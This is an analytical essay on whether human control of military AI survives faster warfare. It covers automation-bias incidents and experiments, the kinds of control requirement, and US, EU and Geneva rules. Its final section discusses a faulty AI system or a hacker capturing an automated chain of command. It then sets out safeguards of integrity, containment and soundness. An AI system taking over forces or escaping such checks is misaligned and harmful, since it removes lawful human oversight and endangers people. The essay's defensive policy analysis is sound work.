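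Spending more than 20 seconds on each target would also have helped little if officers had still checked only the target's sex. The sources said that Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, people who shared a militant's name and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. Most of them would have been men, so checking their sex would not have caught those errors.

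### When a ship or battery has minutes

Air defence crews face deadlines because a missile may arrive before they can identify it. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas and flew towards it. The navy's investigation found that the captain, Will Rogers, had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The ship's missiles killed all 290 people on the airliner.

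Crew members had told Rogers that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and speeding up, but recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system showed it climbing. The investigators thought stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to misread correct data. This was close to the opposite of automation bias, and a crew that trusted its computer more might have held fire. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, followed the same aircraft and judged it no threat. He also had only minutes, but his ship was not in a gunfight.

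The Patriot losses of 2003 came from trusting the computer too much. Patriot is an American missile system that defends against aircraft and missiles. On 23 March, during the invasion of Iraq, a battery's software classified a returning British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery fired and killed both men aboard. According to the British inquiry, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. Waiting a few more seconds could have saved the jet, but the battery's crew might have died if the target had been a missile.

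The army then told crews to keep their launchers on standby, which restored some delay. On 2 April another battery's computer showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes how an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, intending only to prepare and not realising that the system could then fire without another human decision. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready and killed an American pilot, Nathan White.

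Real missiles were rare compared with friendly aircraft. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine enemy ballistic missile attacks in the war's main phase. If the software misclassified one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside nine correct ones. Nearly a third of its alarms would be false, even though it would classify 99.99 per cent of flights correctly.

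People on the loop may also be too slow to stop a mistake once it begins. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two American jets over the Red Sea within about a minute and hit the first, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. A legal officer elsewhere in the strike group noticed that a supposed missile was marked as a friendly aircraft, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the group's watch officer gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The navy blamed human judgement, and its report called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025).

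### Experiments on trusting machines

Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a September 2026 congressional hearing doubted whether human approval was enough when AI leaves less time to intervene. There is strong experimental evidence that people accept bad advice from machines, but much less evidence about how time pressure affects this.

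In an early and influential test in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students watch gauges in a simple flight simulator, some with a computer that pointed out events and some without. The computer was usually right, and the students knew that the gauges were always right. Students with the computer noticed only 59 per cent of the events it failed to mention, while students without it noticed 97 per cent. When the computer gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

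Professionals make similar mistakes. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, but some of the ratings were deliberately wrong. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, and planted errors in half of the language model's advice to one group. In two experiments, Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) asked 558 people to tell enemies from civilians in pictures shown only briefly. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and most participants reversed their choice when it disagreed.

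| Experiment | Comparison | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch, least experienced | AI rating right / wrong | 80% / 20% |
| Dratsch, most experienced | AI rating right / wrong | 82% / 46% |
| Qazi | Advice without errors / with errors in half the cases | 85% / 73% |
| Holbrook | Before / after random advice | About 70% / about 50% |

Experience helped the radiologists, but the best of them still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

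Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much larger experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then saw a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answers. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. Harder tasks and favourable descriptions of the system also affected how far people relied on it. The participants were members of the public, and the experiment did not compare short deadlines with long ones, so it is better evidence about whom to train than about how haste affects decisions.

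Emely Rosbach and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice, with and without time pressure. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but in 7 per cent of cases its wrong advice led them to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it did seem to make them worse, as specialists in a hurry moved further towards the wrong figure. With 28 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on frequency.

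Errors are also harder to find when they are rare, as they are in a mostly correct list. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to look for tools in images resembling baggage scans. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did, partly because they gave up sooner. A more accurate targeting system could therefore make its reviewers less likely to notice the errors that remain.

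### Errors without AI

In 1999, American forces made a mistake much like the one at Minab, without AI. Six weeks into NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to hit a military supply office nearby, but it used a faulty method to locate the building, and the databases that should have revealed the error still listed the embassy at its old address. One intelligence officer doubted the target and phoned colleagues to warn them, but the strike went ahead.

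Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former air force intelligence officer, made the same point about the Chinese ship. "Before AI, we always had bad intel officers," she told Keating, describing people who never ask where their data came from. But she thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the sources. A careless analyst can also do more harm with software that writes 50 reports a day than by writing two a day without it.

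A fair comparison also counts the errors that machines prevent. Kate Goddard and colleagues (2014) had 26 British family doctors prescribe for 20 imaginary patients and then reconsider after seeing computer advice, which was wrong in 6 of the cases. The doctors changed a wrong prescription to a right one in 13.1 per cent of cases and a right one to a wrong one in 5.2 per cent, so accuracy rose from about 50 to 58 per cent. A hospital that banned the software because of the errors it caused would have more wrong prescriptions.

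Military software can fall short of that standard. Military Times cites 2024 figures showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Those figures are old for a system that changes quickly, and they measure image recognition, whereas the error at Minab was in a database.

Supporters of military AI also argue that faster analysis leaves people more time to think. Suppose a targeting staff has 180 working hours a day, and each target needs 4 hours of preparation and 30 minutes of review. The staff can handle 40 targets a day. If software cuts preparation to 10 minutes, the same staff can handle 270 targets with the same 30-minute review, keep to 40 and spend 4 hours and 20 minutes reviewing each one, or choose something in between. In the opening days of a war, commanders have strong reasons to choose more targets,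 because an enemy that survives the first strikes can disperse its forces and fire back.

### Separating the possible causes

A missed error could result from too little time, bad data or misplaced trust, and each would leave different evidence. At Minab, the most useful record would be the date the school entered the target list. If it had been there for months and nobody had reviewed it, the first day's pace cannot be the main cause. If an officer asked for new imagery and went ahead because none had arrived, lack of time becomes much more likely. If staff could easily have opened recent imagery but didn't because Maven had raised no warning, they trusted the software too much.

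In the case of the Chinese ship, investigators would want to know when the analyst received the manifest, when the report was due and whether anyone else read the sources before the aircraft took off. If the analyst had a whole day and never looked beyond the chatbot's answer, lack of time would not explain the failure to check it.

Records from many strikes would be better evidence than any single case. An army could compare how often reviewers reject similar targets on quiet and busy days. If they reject 5 per cent on quiet days and 1 per cent on busy ones, they are probably missing errors when rushed. But commanders may schedule their most reliable targets for a war's busy first day, so the comparison would need to match targets by the age and type of the intelligence behind them.

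An experiment could avoid that problem by giving military analysts old target files with planted errors and changing one condition at a time:

| Main cause of missed errors | 30 minutes instead of one | Current imagery on the screen | No machine recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little time | More caught | Little change | Little change |
| Bad data | Little change | More caught | Little change |
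| Misplaced trust | Little change | Little change | More caught |

The experiment should also combine the conditions, because the causes can depend on each other. Extra time doesn't help a reviewer who has only the old database, but it may help a lot if the reviewer can also search public maps, which had shown the Minab school's play area since 2017. The planted errors would have to be rare, perhaps one file in 100, since analysts who expect a mistake in every second file will search harder than they would in a war. Each analyst would then see only a few errors, so the experiment would need many analysts or many hours from each.

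## Which requirements for human control still work when events speed up

Whether a requirement for human control still works when events speed up depends on what people must do and when. A rule that people must control a weapon could mean that an officer approves every shot, or only that an officer chooses the weapon's settings before the battle. Faster missiles leave less time to approve each shot, but they don't reduce the time available to choose settings beforehand.

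### Six kinds of requirement

Most rules on human control combine some of the following requirements:

| Requirement | Time needed during the event | Protects against | How it fails | Could a rival verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | A full human decision every time | Wrong actions by the machine | Approval comes too late, or the person approves everything | Hardly |
| Veto during a short delay | The length of the delay | Mistakes that a person can spot quickly | Nobody looks before the delay runs out | Hardly |
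| Limits set in advance | None | Actions outside an expected area, period or type of target | The situation changes, or an enemy exploits the limits | Partly, if the limits are physical |
| Power to halt | Time to notice a mistake and stop it | Mistakes that continue or repeat | The harm comes first, or the link fails | Hardly |
| Reserved authority over irreversible or escalating acts | A full human decision, but rarely | Wars and disasters that nobody chose | The leader is dead, rushed or misinformed | Partly, if the weapons need visible preparation |
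| Review afterwards | None | Repetition of the same mistake | The harm is permanent, or nobody acts on the findings | Partly, if the findings are public |

When the person does nothing, a machine that needs approval waits, while a machine subject to a veto goes ahead. An enemy who jams the radio link to a drone therefore stops it from firing if it needs approval, but removes the human check if it is subject to a veto. Overwork has a similar effect. If operators are too busy to read alerts, a drone that needs approval doesn't fire, and one subject to a veto fires unchecked.

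A supervisor's power to halt a system becomes less useful as the system gets faster. If a system launches an interceptor every 5 seconds and its supervisor needs 30 seconds to recognise a mistake, it will have launched six by then. At twice the speed, it will have launched twelve. A limit on the number of launches works better. If the system needs new approval after two launches, a mistake wastes at most two interceptors at any speed.

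Speed also weakens review after an event, even though such review takes no time during the event. If investigators need a week to find a fault in a system that acts 100 times a day, the system will act 700 times before they finish, or 7,000 times if it becomes ten times as fast.

A rival can seldom check which of these requirements a state follows, because the difference between requiring human approval and allowing full autonomy may be a single software setting that an officer can change in seconds. Governments are also secretive about their procedures. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the department's review. Physical arrangements are easier to observe. For example, a drone that carries one hour of fuel cannot hunt for longer than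 that, whatever its software allows.

### Four conditions for surviving acceleration

A requirement for a human decision breaks down only if somebody has to make the decision during the event, the decision takes longer than the response window allows, and a late response does much more harm than a prompt one. The requirement survives if any of these is false. A decision can fit the window either because the person is quick enough or because something holds the window open, so there are four conditions, any of which is enough:

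- The person's time fits the window.
- Waiting is cheap, because forces or systems survive the first blow.
- All parties face the same delay, and it is long enough for a person to decide.
- People make the decision before the event.

A person who can decide in the time available today may be too slow next year. Under the fixed-delay formula from the cyber cases, a large enough speed-up always makes a person too slow. This limit does not apply when a state loses little by waiting. If it can absorb an attack and respond a day later, it matters little whether the attack took an hour or a minute.

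A delay that applies to all sides also works however fast events move, as batch auctions and circuit breakers do in financial markets, but somebody has to enforce it. If people decide on a response in advance, no time is spent deciding during the event, though they have to judge a situation they have not yet seen.

### Five cases

The conditions give different answers for different tasks:

| Task | Person's time fits? | Waiting cheap? | Same delay for all? | Possible to decide beforehand? | Requirement that survives |
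|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defending a ship from missiles | Sometimes | No | No | Yes | Limits set in advance |
| Isolating a hacked computer | Sometimes | Rarely | No | Yes | Limits set in advance, then review |
| Retaliating for a cyber attack | Yes | Usually | No | Badly | Approval of each action |
| Striking a fixed target | Yes | Usually | No | Partly | Approval of each action |
| Launching nuclear weapons | Barely | If enough forces survive | No | Only at great risk | Reserved authority |

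A missile that flies just above the waves stays below a ship's horizon until it is about 27 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, it arrives 90 seconds later. Suppose the ship's machines need 20 seconds, including the interceptor's flight, and the captain needs 25 seconds to approve the shot. The response takes 45 seconds, so the captain has time to approve it. If the missile and the ship's machines become three times as fast, the missile arrives in 30 seconds, but the response takes about 32 because the captain still needs 25.

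The captain can still decide beforehand what the system may fire at by itself. In a battle, that might include anything low, fast and heading for the ship, but never the place it came from. When the danger passes, the captain should go back to approving each shot, because an unknown aircraft is then far more likely to be an airliner than an attacker.

An organization can also give advance permission to isolate an ordinary office computer, because a mistake is easy to reverse. Shutting down a hospital's records system still needs a person's approval at the time, but the hospital can reduce the harm from waiting by keeping copies of the records that an intruder cannot reach.

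Blocking a cyber attack protects the victim only if it happens quickly, but retaliation has no such deadline. It does not stop the damage already under way, and it will have much the same effect a week later. Identifying the culprit can also take a long time. The FBI publicly blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures 25 days after it came to light. In 2018, the attackers who disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea planted clues that pointed to North Korea, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers. A system that retaliated automatically on the early evidence might have hit the wrong country.

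A state can wait for an investigation before it retaliates, unless the attack could destroy its means of retaliation. Even then, it can wait if it keeps those means on separate networks with working backups.

A building does not move, so a person usually has time to approve a strike on it, however quickly software can plan the strike. The review failures in the Iran war involved large numbers of targets and poor information, and reviewers did not have to decide before an incoming missile hit. An army can handle a large number of targets by striking no more each day than its reviewers can check. But if a mobile launcher is about to fire from beside the building, the launcher becomes the target, and waiting could let it fire.

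A president would have only a few minutes to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, which is barely enough. Deciding in advance would be fast enough, but delegating launch authority to officers or a machine makes a mistaken launch more likely. The remaining option is to wait without losing the ability to retaliate, which depends on having enough submarines and commanders that will survive an attack. A government that wants meaningful human control over nuclear launch therefore has to protect its forces as well as require a person's approval.

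### What limits set in advance cannot foresee

A limit on what a system may attack can become wrong within hours. Suppose an officer lets a system attack any vehicle in a valley until nightfall, because the only vehicles there are enemy tanks. At noon the tanks leave and a convoy of refugees arrives. The system can check the time and its position, but it may not be able to tell that the reason for the permission no longer holds.

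Limits can also be too general from the start. After an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, the British inquiry found that the software's criteria for recognising radar-seeking missiles were too broad. They covered missiles from all over the world, but the battery only needed to recognise those Iraq might fire.

Short permissions are less likely to become inappropriate before they expire. If events that make a permission inappropriate happen at random about once a day, the chance of one occurring before the permission expires is 28 per cent for an eight-hour permission and 4 per cent for a one-hour permission. However, somebody has to renew the one-hour permission eight times as often.

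Faster events can therefore affect decisions made in advance too. Suppose a permission stays appropriate for about six hours and an officer needs 30 minutes to reconsider it. If the battle becomes 24 times as fast, the permission stays appropriate for only 15 minutes, so it is out of date before the officer has finished. The real effect is probably smaller, because refugees and fishing boats will not move faster just because weapons do. But armed forces that react faster will also change position faster, and the officer has to keep up with them.

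### American rules on autonomous weapons

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot. The Directive applies to autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets by themselves once switched on.

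Its more specific requirements mostly take effect before an attack. Autonomous weapons must finish each engagement "within a timeframe and geographic area" that matches the commander's and operator's intentions, or else stop or get further input from the operator. Operators also need clear procedures for switching functions off. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it.

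These requirements still work when events speed up because people make the decisions in advance. One exemption from senior review closely matches the ship case. It covers supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships from attacks too sudden or numerous for operators to handle themselves, provided that the targets are objects and not people. The test gives weaker support to another exemption, which covers systems that defend unmanned vehicles and vessels. Losing an unmanned boat costs money but kills no one on board, so there is less reason to risk a mistaken shot to save it.

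Three of the other cases fall largely outside the Directive's review. The Directive excludes cyber capabilities, so it covers neither isolating a hacked computer nor retaliating for a cyber attack. A missile that flies to coordinates chosen by people does not need the senior review. Software that only recommends targets may not count as a weapon system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close that gap by treating the software that links the steps from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right.

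On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a revision of the Directive within 90 days and a review every year. The order, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for faster adoption of AI but also requires systems to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor them and "take corrective action as needed". This power to halt or correct a system weakens as events speed up. The Pentagon appears not to have published the revision by early December, so the 2023 version remains the latest public text.

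The order alarmed some members of Congress. In June 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of any revision that shortened testing or curtailed human judgement (Gallego 2026). In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official responds to such worries by saying that under the Directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". If that means a human approves each action, it contradicts the Directive's text. Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that he was less worried about the update because the military would want reliable weapons, but that Congress could usefully write a requirement for human judgement into law.

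A Senate committee had drafted such a law in June, as part of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would require operator supervision, a way to intervene or stop the system, a return to manual control if something fails, and records of how the system chose its targets. It would also create a register of failures and near misses, which would make later reviews more useful. Congress was still working on the bill in late October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for it to include strong safeguards.

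Testing deserves more attention. If people exercise their judgement mainly when they design, test and approve a weapon, shortening the tests removes human control as surely as leaving out a stop button. The committee's draft relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office to check that weapons work against enemies who adapt, but the Arms Control Association notes that the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds.

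### Nuclear laws and pledges

American law already includes a statement of policy on AI and nuclear weapons. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* reproduces the statement, under which AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" when the military carries out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This covers the step after the decision, so it does not prevent AI from producing the warning or advice the president relies on.

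In 2024 Senator Edward Markey and three colleagues proposed a stricter version that would have required a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" such decisions. The Congressional Record (2024) shows only that they submitted it. But the Biden administration had already adopted nearly the same wording in the framework that accompanied its 2024 memorandum on AI and national security. The framework forbade agencies to remove the human from these actions.

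President Trump's June 2026 order rescinded that memorandum and its associated guidance. EPIC, a privacy group critical of the order, notes in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the old framework prohibited certain uses and that the new order has no such framework. A classified annex may contain one. The Senate committee's draft would prohibit using AI in any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", but not in choosing nuclear targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning that use in a separate bill.

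The United States and China made a similar pledge in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement (*On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, White House, 2024). The statement does not define human control or include a way to check compliance.

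All these texts reserve launch authority for a person, which is the right kind of requirement for an irreversible act. But none of them gives that person more time or better information. A president who accepted an AI system's false warning and ordered a launch within three minutes would have complied with all of them. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the principle into operational safeguards. One might be a rule that no officer may recommend a launch until two independent kinds of sensor have detected the attack. Another might be a commitment never to plan on launching before the first warhead lands, though only states whose forces could survive a first strike could safely make it.

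### Europe's AI Act and the talks in Geneva

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output and to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar. They must also be made aware of automation bias. The article requires human confirmation before action only for systems that identify people remotely from a face or other bodily feature, and two people must normally confirm each match.

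Most of Article 14 therefore relies on the power to halt, supported by design decisions made in advance. This approach suits a system that screens job applications, where a supervisor can reverse a bad decision the next day, but it would do little to control one that causes lasting harm within seconds. The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which rules out three of the five cases and usually a government's retaliation for a cyber attack. Software that isolates hacked computers will rarely count as high-risk because, under the Act's preamble, components used solely for cybersecurity do not qualify as safety components of critical infrastructure. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

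States are discussing autonomous weapons separately in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of government experts, which met there twice in 2026, was asked to propose elements of a possible agreement in time for the convention's review conference in November. The group's draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states would achieve by limiting a weapon's types of target and the duration, area and scale of its operation.

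Like the American Directive, the draft relies heavily on limits set in advance, so it could still work when events speed up. Its main weaknesses have little to do with speed. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement, and in late 2025 Russia and the United States both voted against a General Assembly resolution supporting the talks. States also disagree about what the talks cover. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that there is no agreed international definition of lethal autonomous weapons, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* adds that people routinely confuse the terms for different degrees of autonomy. Even with a shared definition, verification would be difficult, because an inspector who found a legal weapon could not be sure how its owner would configure it in a war.

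### The objection that the slower side loses

Critics of requirements for human control argue that a state that keeps a person in the loop will lose to one that doesn't. If two drones each need one second to aim and fire, and one must also wait five seconds for approval, the other will always fire first. If both drones aim and fire faster, the side that waits for approval only loses sooner.

The argument has influence in Washington. American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, and the Congressional Research Service reports that some senior leaders think the United States may have to develop them if its competitors do. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) relayed Western press reports that revised American targeting doctrine describes a possible move to systems in which AI initiates actions under human control, citing the speed of future war and rivals' progress.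 This is weak evidence of what the doctrine contains, because Sputnik is a Russian state outlet reporting secondhand.

The objection to requiring human approval of each action holds when a person cannot decide in time, waiting has serious consequences, and nothing forces both sides to accept the same delay. Examples include close combat between drones and defence against a supersonic missile or a large salvo. The objection also holds when an enemy can cut the communication link between the person and the weapon. In Ukraine, jamming often cut pilots' connections to their drones, so both sides built drones that could follow a target on their own during the final approach.

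If waiting for approval would lose a duel, that is a reason to give approval beforehand. A commander who permits drones to attack aircraft in a certain area for the next hour adds no delay to any shot, and still decides where, when and against what they may fight. The objection that approval takes too long is weaker still for retaliation, strikes on fixed targets, and nuclear launch by a state with survivable forces, because the other side gains little by being a few minutes quicker.

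### Survivable forces

A state can often make waiting less dangerous without trusting its rival or reaching an agreement with it. It can put missiles on submarines, disperse aircraft, keep spare command posts and store backups away from the main network. If the rival then automates its decisions, the state may suffer a faster first attack but can still respond.

This protection costs money, and it does not work for everything. A crewed ship has to stop an incoming missile before impact, however many other ships the navy has. Losses may also add up, because a state that can withstand losing 5 per cent of its aircraft while it confirms that it is under attack cannot withstand this 20 times. Survivable forces therefore give a state time to make rare, grave decisions, but help much less with a long series of small ones.

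### Agreed pauses and hotlines

Rivals can also try to preserve each other's time to decide. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to transmit and decode, and the two governments set up a direct link the following year. Since 1988, an agreement has also required them to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching long-range ballistic missiles, so that a test does not look like an attack.

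A hotline can end fighting as well as prevent it. On 10 May 2025, the fourth day of the conflict between India and Pakistan, Pakistan's head of military operations telephoned his Indian counterpart at 3.35 p.m. and they agreed that firing would stop at 5 p.m., according to India's foreign secretary. The call could not have helped Pakistani officers who had less than a minute to judge an incoming missile.

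Crisis communication also depends on the other side answering the call. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. When Biden and Xi met in 2024, they affirmed the need to keep military channels open, including contacts between regional commanders. Such contacts work best if commanders use them in quiet times and agree beforehand what a call means. In a crisis, a leader who distrusts the other side may take a reassuring message for a trick.

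Physical separation creates a delay that both sides can observe. If two armies keep their armed drones 100 kilometres apart and the drones fly at 50 metres a second, each side has about 33 minutes between a launch and an attack. Satellites or observers can check the distance, which is much easier than checking software. After the 1973 war, Egypt and Israel accepted a buffer zone in the Sinai, where American-run sensors monitored the main passes and gave both sides warning. If the drones flew at 200 metres a second, the delay would shrink to about 8 minutes, and the sides would need to be 400 kilometres apart to restore it.

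### The cost of one's own mistakes

The duel between drones leaves out the possibility that a drone fires at the wrong target. In a real war, the side that never waits for human approval will shoot down some of its own aircraft, kill civilians and perhaps bring a neutral country into the fighting. Requiring approval is worthwhile if the mistakes it prevents would do more harm than the slower responses.

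Let r be the share of alarms that are real, c the share of false alarms that a person catches, E the harm from acting on a false alarm and L the extra harm from responding late to a real one. If every real alarm suffers from the delay, approval is worthwhile when:

(1 − r) × c × E > r × L

Suppose a person who must approve each shot catches half of the false alarms. If one alarm in ten is real, requiring approval is worthwhile when a mistaken shot does more than about 0.22 times as much harm as a late one (0.1/0.45). If nine in ten are real, a mistaken shot must do more than 18 times as much harm (0.9/0.05). A crew may therefore be right to have a person approve every shot in peacetime and to stop doing so under heavy attack.

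For nuclear launch, real alarms have been extremely rare, and a mistake could lead to the destruction of one's own country (E). For a missile battery under attack, a mistake may destroy one aircraft (E), while waiting too long may lose a whole base (L). If reviewers approve whatever the machine recommends, c is zero, and requiring their approval adds delay without preventing any mistakes.

This reply will not persuade a government that expects to lose the war if it waits, because L then includes everything it values. It also does not help when most of the harm from a mistake falls on others and the government gives that harm little weight.

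### Safeguards inside an automated command

All the requirements so far assume that the person giving the orders is authorised to give them and has lawful aims. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Torges (2026) considers what happens as AI replaces the officers between the top commander and the weapons. Soldiers normally obey, but they can question an order, carry it out slowly or refuse it if it is plainly unlawful. Perfectly obedient machines would remove that protection. A hacker, a leader attempting a coup or a faulty AI system could then take over much of an army by capturing a single point near the top of the chain of command.

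Torges proposes borrowing three kinds of safeguard from the control of nuclear weapons. Integrity of command means weapons act only on genuine orders, which cryptographic codes can confirm. Containment limits how much of the force any one commander or system can reach, and avoids flaws that all parts share. Soundness of command checks the order itself, for example by requiring two people to agree or by letting lower-level units refuse orders on narrow grounds such as illegality.

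Computers can check a code in a fraction of a second, and designers set up containment long before a war, so neither safeguard slows a response by much. Waiting for a second person's agreement takes longer. States could require it only for committing a large part of the force or changing the limits on autonomous weapons, not for single shots. A machine that refused orders on narrow legal grounds would add almost no delay, but it would share the weakness of all limits set in advance, because somebody would have to define an unlawful order without knowing the circumstances.

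Containment makes very large losses less likely, but it does not lower the average loss. Suppose an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of breaking into any given control system during a war. If one system runs the whole force, there is a 5 per cent chance of losing everything. If ten separate systems each run a tenth, the average loss is still 5 per cent of the force, and the chance of losing at least one part rises to 40 per cent. But the chance of losing more than half falls to about 3 in a million. That last figure holds only if the attacker has to break into each system separately. If all ten run the same software with the same flaw, the chance of losing everything could be close to 5 per cent again.

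Commanders have good reason to want integrity and containment, because these protect their control against outsiders. But Torges expects them to resist checks on the soundness of their orders, because they would be restricting themselves. A legislature could impose these checks instead, but neither the American Directive nor the Senate committee's draft, as the Arms Control Association describes it, requires a second person to agree before an automated force attacks.
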